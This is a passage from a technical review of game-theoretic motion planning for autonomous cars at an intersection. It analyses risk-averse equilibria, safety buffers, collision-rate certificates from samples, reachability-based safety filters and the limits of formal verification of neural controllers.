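The go-or-yield game shows how demanding this is. If both cars have θ = 0.005, each needs an ε of 200. In the symmetric equilibrium, each goes 25% of the time, so they crash in about 6% of encounters. With θ = 0.05 and ε = 20, each goes 5% of the time and they crash in 0.25% of encounters. Two precise, risk-neutral players who choose at random would crash in 0.01% of encounters.

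The theorem is therefore more promising for predicting people than for controlling vehicles. Mazumdar and colleagues found parameters inside the easy region that reproduce people's average choices in 13 laboratory games to within 1%. The games were simple, with two players and none of the time pressure of a crossing. The method also extends to games with several steps, but only if the states and actions are finite, so a designer would first have to divide the intersection into a grid.

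### What a safety buffer captures

In the deterministic equilibrium, the only allowance for uncertainty is a safety buffer. A type 5 player's wider collision zone adds 3 m before the crossing, and the softened edge of the penalty adds a little more. A risk-averse player in a noisy game would also leave extra room, but the amount would depend on the noise.

The yielding car from the co-state section would only just miss the other car if it left no extra room. Leaving m metres of extra room adds about 3.7m² to its loss. Suppose a crash adds 1,000 and the car's position has a random error when the other car clears the crossing. The table gives the best amount of extra room and the resulting chance of a crash, where the risk-averse player uses θ = 0.005.

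| Standard deviation of the error | Risk-neutral player | Risk-averse player |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.15 m | 0.54 m, 1 in 6,400 | 0.66 m, 1 in 185,000 |
| 0.30 m | 0.97 m, 1 in 1,600 | 1.23 m, 1 in 46,000 |

The risk-averse player leaves 12 to 26 cm more room and crashes about 29 times less often. A deterministic game with the right buffer could reproduce any one entry in this table and would be much easier to solve. This supports the Arizona State approach as long as the error stays the same.

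But a fixed buffer does not adjust to conditions. A 0.66 m buffer chosen for an error of 0.15 m would allow a crash in 1 of 72 such encounters if rain or a worse sensor doubled the error. A buffer big enough for the worst conditions would cause needless waiting in good ones. The type 5 zone is more than twice as wide as any buffer in the table, so it would cope with much larger errors but make the car brake more than it needs to on a clear day.

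A buffer also does not protect against a driver who fails to yield at all, because a metre of extra room makes little difference when the other car follows a different plan. In the go-or-yield game, a risk-averse player responds to this risk by giving up its turn, but a deterministic player expects the other car to follow the equilibrium and goes.

Some planners limit the probability of a collision directly. *Chance-Constrained Iterative Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games* (2022) extends the iterative linear-quadratic solver to noisy motion and observations, and handles such limits without the trial-and-error tuning of penalty weights that an earlier method needed. *Risk-Constrained Interactive Safety under Behavior Uncertainty for Autonomous Driving* (2021) argues that planners which never enter a fixed safety zone drive too cautiously in dense traffic. It cites studies in which people accept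 some probability of entering that zone, and allows the same in a game between the car and drivers whose behaviour is uncertain. A limit on probability is easier to interpret than a value of θ. However, it treats a scrape and a high-speed crash alike unless each has its own limit, whereas entropic risk and CVaR account for severity.

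## Safety evidence and safety guarantees

The hybrid value network drove two aggressive cars through 600 simulated encounters at the intersection without a collision. Zhang and colleagues used the same network in both cars and tested it only on avoidable conflicts from the training range.

### What zero collisions in 600 runs shows

If the true collision rate is p, the chance of 600 runs without a collision is (1 − p)^600. At p = 0.5% that chance is 5%, so the test rules out rates above 0.5% with 95% confidence. A rate of 0.5% is one crash in 200 conflicts, which would still be far too high for a road car.

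The upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean runs, so a limit of one in a million takes about 3 million runs. Simulating them would take a few hours on one processor core. Solving the boundary value problem for every start, at 5 s each, would take nearly six months, but a tester needs to solve it only for the starts that led to a crash, to see whether the crash was avoidable.

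For a smooth network, such as the group's *tanh* networks, the true rate cannot be exactly zero. Recall the single point that represents both cars, which passes below the box if car 1 goes first and above it if car 2 does. With a smooth network, a small change in the start changes the route only a little. If the start shifts gradually from car 1 being well ahead to car 2 being well ahead, the route shifts gradually from below the box to above it. For some start in between, it runs through the middle of the box, which is a crash, and the same happens from every start close enough to that one. The 600 runs show that such starts are rare. (The argument does not cover ReLU networks, whose slopes jump, but those crashed more often in the tests.)

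The test also contains only one kind of opponent. Suppose both cars are travelling at 18 m/s, with car 1 at 19 m and car 2 at 16 m, and the crossing runs from 34 to 39 m. The learned equilibrium has car 1 go first. If the driver of car 2 expects to go first and accelerates at 10 m/s², car 2 is in the crossing from 0.82 s to 1.00 s. If car 1 holds its speed, it is there from 0.83 s to 1.11 s. The cars then overlap for about 0.17 s, which adds about 1,700 to each player's loss.

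Car 1's network would react to the other car's speed, but in states that no solved trajectory passes through. The collision rate therefore doesn't show how safe the network would be with that driver, a reckless one, or people in general. The closest test started each car with the wrong belief about the other's type, and the hybrid network's collision rate rose to between 2% and 3%.

### Equilibrium and the worst case

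A Nash equilibrium protects a player only if the other player plays its equilibrium strategy. In the go-or-yield game, going is better if the other driver yields, but yielding gives the better guarantee because it limits the loss to 10 whatever the other car does.

In a zero-sum game, the opponent's equilibrium policy is already the most harmful one against the player's equilibrium policy. If the player follows its equilibrium policy, its loss therefore cannot exceed the equilibrium value, whatever the opponent does. Engineers who want a guarantee usually solve a zero-sum game for this reason, even when a general-sum game describes the drivers better.

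For the intersection, let a car's *depth* be its distance inside the crossing, in metres from the nearer end, and negative when it is outside. Let c be the smaller of the two cars' depths, so that c is positive only while both cars are inside. Car 1 tries to keep c low. An adversary in car 2 sees each acceleration that car 1 chooses and replies with the one that is worst for car 1. The *safety value* S of a state is the largest c that will occur before the end if both play this way. Working backwards in short steps of length h, as for the ordinary value, gives

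S(x, t) = the larger of c(x) and [min over u₁, max over u₂, of S(next state, t + h)].

The states where S is positive, from which the adversary can force a collision, form the *backward reachable set*. Feng and colleagues use the same recursion with the opposite sign, as most papers on reachability do, so positive values mean that a state is safe. As in other zero-sum games, the equation has a single correct solution.

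S has a simple formula when both cars start at the same speed from the group's test range, where neither can stop before the crossing. If the cars are g metres apart, then

S = (5 − g)/2.

The adversary can achieve this much by copying car 1's acceleration, which keeps the gap at g. If g is less than the 5 m length of the crossing, both cars will be inside it at the same time. Car 1 can hold the adversary to this amount by accelerating fully if it is ahead or braking fully if it is behind, because an adversary with the same limits cannot close the gap.

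The group's test starts lie between 15 and 20 m, so at equal speeds the gap is less than 5 m for nearly all of them. A worst-case driver could therefore force a crash from nearly all of these starts, including those where the learned policy had no collisions. No controller can guarantee worst-case safety when an encounter begins this late.

### Safety filters and their price

A *safety filter* combines the two kinds of policy. At every step, it does the following:

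1. It looks up S for the current state.
2. If S is safely below zero, it passes on the learned policy's acceleration.
3. If S is close to zero, it replaces that acceleration with the one that keeps S lowest.

If S is exact, a car that starts outside the backward reachable set stays outside it. Gentler versions use the acceleration closest to the learned policy's that keeps S from rising towards zero too quickly.

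The filter has to act early because a car travelling at 18 m/s and braking at 5 m/s² needs 32.4 m to stop. A car level with another must therefore start braking 32 m before the crossing, and it can be travelling at most 10 m/s when it is 10 m away. With a braking limit of 8 m/s², which is more realistic for a road car, the stopping distance falls to about 20 m.

The usual reply to complaints that safety filters are too cautious is that a filter overrides the learned policy only near the edge of the unsafe set. This is a good reply when the cars have equal speeds. A car with a lead of more than 5 m is then safe even from an adversary, so the filter never intervenes. With a lead of less than 5 m, the cars would have overlapped if neither had reacted.

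Safety filters that preserve a car's ability to stop can cause deadlock when two cars must settle who goes first. Suppose two cars with these filters reach a crossing at the same time. Both brake and come to rest at its edge. A car accelerating from rest at 10 m/s² takes 1 s to cross 5 m, and the other car could enter during that time, so neither filter ever lets its car go. This is the frozen robot problem, and it arises because the filter does not account for the other driver's reasons for avoiding a crash.

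Filters do better against hazards that do not react to the car. Feng and colleagues trained one for model racing cars, with the track boundary as the hazard and an adversary that makes the car drift sideways and weakens its controls. In 50 simulated runs of 40 s with a deliberately poorly tuned controller, the filtered car never hit the boundary, either on tracks used in training or on new ones, and averaged over 9 m/s with a top speed of 10 m/s. Without the filter, the controller crashed in 56% of runs on the training tracks and 48% on the new ones. A physical car with the filter completed 10 laps without a collision despite a delay of about 50 ms, while the unfiltered controller hit the boundary three times in its first lap.

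Their network also takes the strength of the adversary as an input, so the operator can choose how much misbehaviour to guard against. The same idea could make a filter for the intersection less cautious. If the other driver's acceleration stays within 1 m/s² of the learned equilibrium, the other car is at most 0.72 m from its expected position after 1.2 s, roughly when the cars reach the crossing. That is about one step in player type, and far less than the filter must allow for a driver who may do anything. The guarantee then depends on the 1 m/s² assumption, which a driver playing the other equilibrium would break at once.

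Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* that a filter can make behavior short-sighted or too cautious because it corrects a controller that was planned without regard to safety. They put the safety value into the planner instead. The robot plans a short stretch of motion that must end in a state from which it can stay safe indefinitely. If one plan meets this condition, the next one can too, because the robot can always finish the old plan and then follow the safe policy.

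The proof requires an exact safety value, but Wang and colleagues learned an approximate one for their robot arm, which has 14 state variables, and added a small buffer. Their model has no opponent, so applying the method to the intersection would bring back the adversary and the deadlock.

### Learning the safety value in larger games

A grid-based solver can compute S for the intersection, but not for the narrow road or the drones. DeepReach, the physics-informed solver whose training schedule Zhang and colleagues borrowed, was designed for this kind of zero-sum problem. Its successors try to fix its reliance on accurate slopes and the direction of its errors.

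Feng and colleagues avoid the slopes by using the value comparison described earlier. They also divide the time horizon into windows and train a separate network for each, starting with the last. Once a window's network is accurate, they freeze it and use it as the end condition for the window before. At that stage they check the network against simulated runs and penalise it more for calling an unsafe state safe than for the opposite mistake.

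On the benchmark in which two cars pass a stranded vehicle, a game with ten state variables, the policy failed in 286 of 100,000 runs. An older measure, the *false positive rate*, would make this result look much worse. It is the share of truly unsafe states that the network calls safe, and Feng and colleagues estimate it by counting failed runs as unsafe states. Since the network called every test state safe, the false positive rate is 100%. Like a collision rate, this figure means little without its denominator, which here is only the 286 failed runs.

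*Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also trains without differentiating the network's slopes. It solves for S one time slice at a time. Each update blends the known value one slice later with the current estimate a short move away. The weight on the current estimate is below 1, so repeated updates shrink any error, at least halving it each round when the steps in time and along the motion are equal. The paper proves that the exact scheme converges to the correct viscosity solution as the steps shrink, which the usual physics-informed training does not guarantee.

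For each state, Lee and colleagues also simulate the current policy for several steps, take a second estimate from a later slice that is already trained, and keep the more pessimistic of the two. The simulated policy cannot do better than the best one, so the second estimate errs towards caution as long as the later slice is accurate. In their tests with up to 40 state variables, the method found the edge of the safe set more accurately than physics-informed solvers and was less sensitive to the learning rate.

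A safety filter that misclassifies a safe state as unsafe brakes needlessly, but one that misclassifies an unsafe state as safe lets the car drive on until a crash is unavoidable. Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, prove that ordinary residual training favors the second, more dangerous error. A function that satisfies the reachability equation almost everywhere and has the right end condition is never more cautious than the true solution and may be more optimistic. The zigzag in the corridor is also too optimistic, since it gives a robot in the middle an exit time of zero. Trained networks satisfy the equation only approximately, so in practice they err in both directions.

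Jang and Xiao replace the equation with two one-sided conditions on the estimate Ŝ, given here with positive values meaning unsafe:

- Ŝ is at least as large as c in every state.
- Wherever Ŝ is zero or negative, some control keeps it from rising as time passes.

A car that starts with Ŝ at or below zero and uses that control keeps Ŝ at or below zero. Since c is never larger than Ŝ, c also stays at or below zero and the car never crashes. The estimate may be too cautious, but every state where Ŝ is at or below zero is safe.

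The network's output satisfies the first condition by design, apart from some smoothing. Training then enlarges the region that the network marks as safe and penalises violations of the second condition, while searching for the obstacle layouts that violate it most. In Jang and Xiao's tests with a simple car among obstacles, their method had near-zero collisions and a safe region about as large as the one DeepReach found when trained separately for each layout.

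They present the guarantee as a goal of training and do not claim that the trained network meets it, because a search over samples can miss a violation. Their obstacles also have no controls of their own. If the game included another driver, the second condition would have to hold whatever that driver did, so the safe region would shrink.

A safety value can also describe an existing policy. In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) learn to predict the worst safety violation that a humanoid robot will suffer if it keeps following its current policy. The same method could warn when two cars that follow a learned equilibrium are on course to crash. The accuracy of its predictions would depend on the simulated runs used to train it, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge can give biased labels.

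### Certificates from samples

A designer can test a finished policy without knowing anything about how it works. Suppose the policy's true violation rate is above ε. The chance that N independent test runs are all clean is then below (1 − ε)^N. If N is large enough to make this number at most β, a clean test shows with confidence 1 − β that the rate is at most ε. Solving for N gives

N ≥ ln(1/β) / ln(1/(1 − ε)).

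| Largest violation rate, ε | Confidence, 1 − β | Clean runs needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 1% | 99.9% | 688 |
| 1% | 1 − 10⁻¹⁰ | 2,292 |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 6,905 |
| 0.0001% | 99.9% | 6.9 million |

Raising the confidence level takes few extra runs, but lowering the violation rate takes many. The formula does not depend on the number of state variables, so a game with twelve variables needs no more runs than one with four. With the group's 600 runs without a violation, the formula gives 99.8% confidence that the violation rate is at most 1%. This bound applies to two copies of the network playing each other from starting states drawn from the test range.

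The formula assumes that the designer fixed the policy and the set of starts before drawing the samples. *From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general result, N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d), which applies when the samples determine d adjustable numbers. With one such number, a rate of 1% and 99.9% confidence, this requires 1,582 runs. A designer who keeps retraining until a network passes a 688-run test also weakens the certificate, because each attempt is another chance to pass by luck.

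Smith and colleagues apply this to a racing drone that overtakes an opponent, with 12 state variables in all. Before the race, they simulate pairs of nearby starts under the same controls and record how far the trajectories drift apart. They subtract an allowance for this drift from the safety margin, which leaves a cautious set of starts where they trust the learned policy. During the race, the program extends the set where it needs to:

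1. It finds the point on the set's boundary nearest to the drone and draws a ball around it.
2. It simulates the policy from random states in the ball.
3. If any run fails, it shrinks the ball to exclude that state and draws new samples.
4. When a whole batch is clean, it accepts the ball.

Outside the accepted region, a conventional planner steers the drone back towards it. The final batch is a valid test because the program draws it after fixing the ball's size, but Smith and colleagues leave a guarantee for the whole procedure to future work.

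Feng and colleagues use certificates to compare solvers. They tighten the threshold for classifying a state as safe until they can certify a violation rate of at most 1% with confidence 1 − 10⁻¹⁰. In the game with the stranded vehicle, their network classified 5.0% of all states as safe, and they could certify 3.8%. They could certify no states for either of the other two methods, although one had classified 13% of states as safe.

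All these certificates hold only for the distribution that supplied the samples. A 1% failure rate may come from failures scattered across the starting positions or concentrated in a small region. If the starting positions are uniform over the group's 5 m range, the cars are within 2.5 cm of level in 1% of starts, so a policy that crashed from every one of those starts would still satisfy a 1% limit. If upstream traffic lights released cars in step, making these near-level arrivals ten times as common in real traffic as in the samples, the same policy would crash in 10% of conflicts.

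Conformal prediction, a related method, uses past data to set an error limit. It requires past and future cases to be interchangeable, and *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) points out that data from systems under feedback control often break this requirement.

The test distribution also includes the other driver's behavior. A certificate from runs in which both cars follow the network therefore does not apply when a human drives the second car, however many runs there are.

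### Proving that a network is safe in its control loop

Formal verification covers every starting state in a set without sampling. A verifier takes a box of starting states, bounds the accelerations the network can output for any state in the box, and uses the equations of motion to compute a region that must contain every possible next state. It repeats this from each new region until the end of the game. If the region never touches the unsafe states, the policy is safe from the entire box.

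A verifier's limits on the state grow looser at every step. For example, suppose a state x lies between −1 and 1, the controller is u = −x, and each step adds 0.1u to x. After one step, the true range of x shrinks to ±0.9, but a verifier that treats x and u as unrelated numbers, each between −1 and 1, gets ±1.1. After 30 steps, the true range is ±0.04 and the verifier's is ±17, which is too wide to prove anything useful.

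Zhang and colleagues (2023) state that their method does not provide a safety certificate. They describe verification as limited to networks of about four layers with 20 units each, and give a quadrotor with six state variables as an example of what the tools could handle. The tools have since improved, but the problem remains.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition between four verification tools on the same 12 benchmarks as the year before. The table compares two of these benchmarks with the group's intersection game.

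| System | State variables | Network | Starts to verify |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cruise control behind a braking car | 6 | 5 layers of 20 units | Own car: 1 m of road and 0.2 m/s of speed |
| Car that steers to a target | 4 | 1 layer of 500 units | 5 cm by 5 cm, 0.01 rad, 0.01 m/s |
| Intersection game | 4 | 2 networks, each with 3 layers of 64 units | Each car: 5 m of road and 7 m/s of speed |

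The intersection networks are no longer much larger than the benchmark networks, but their set of starting states is much larger. Covering it with boxes spanning 1 m in position and 0.2 m/s in speed for each car would take about 31,000 proofs. With boxes as small as those in the steering benchmark, it would take about 5 billion.

The benchmarks are also easier because neither includes a second player with its own policy. In the cruise control problem, the car in front brakes according to a fixed script. In the competition's aircraft collision-avoidance problem, the intruder flies a straight path.

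In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) still call scalability "the central obstacle" and write that the best solvers do not yet handle the networks and dynamics of real autonomous systems. They divide current tools into two families. The first moves a region forward step by step and loses precision. The second encodes the network and the motion together as one optimisation problem, which is precise but fails on large networks.

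Akinwande and colleagues' method puts linear upper and lower bounds on the equations of motion, the same form that fast network verifiers use. A graphics card can then compute bounds for the network and the motion together over all time steps, which preserves the link between x and u that the simple verifier lost. Where the bounds are too loose, the program splits the problem into smaller pieces and tries again. They report significant improvements over earlier tools.

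Directly verifying planners with millions of units is intractable, according to *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*. Its method uses the large network to propose a path and verifies only a small controller that keeps the robot close to that path.

### What could be certified for a general-sum policy today

For the intersection, better verification tools alone would not prove the learned policy safe from every start in the test range, because a smooth network crashes from some of them. A precise enough verifier would find one of these crashes.

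A designer could get around this by using a fixed rule, instead of the network, to decide which car goes first. The car nearer the crossing could go first, for example, and both cars would keep to that order for the rest of the encounter. Each order would have its own network, and a verifier would only have to show that the route stays on one side of the box. Akinwande and colleagues allow a bounded disturbance at every step, so the proof could also cover a driver whose acceleration differs from the network's by up to a chosen amount.

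The intersection problem is a promising candidate for formal verification because its motion is linear, it has four state variables, and the two networks have 384 hidden units between them. However, the controller uses the network's derivatives, so the verifier would have to bound those derivatives, which take more computation than the network's output. A network that outputs the co-state or the acceleration directly would be easier to verify. The group's published collision tests do not include a formal safety proof.

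Even with a fixed rule, nearly level starts would remain a problem. If each car measures the gap with an error of 10 cm, each may conclude that it is ahead. The cars could settle this by radio or by a priority rule that does not depend on position, such as giving way to the right. Otherwise they would have to slow down early enough to stop.

For the narrow road and the drones, a certificate from samples is the realistic option. Simulating 688 drone encounters takes seconds, but the result would hold only for the network, range of starts and opponent tested. A more useful test would draw opponents at random from a pool that includes other player types, solutions with the opposite passing order, self-play policies and models of human drivers. The 1% limit would apply to the pool as a whole, so the designer would need to test each kind of opponent separately to find which ones cause crashes.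 Even a certificate for human drivers would hold only while they drive like the models in the pool, and people may drive differently once they learn how the robot responds.
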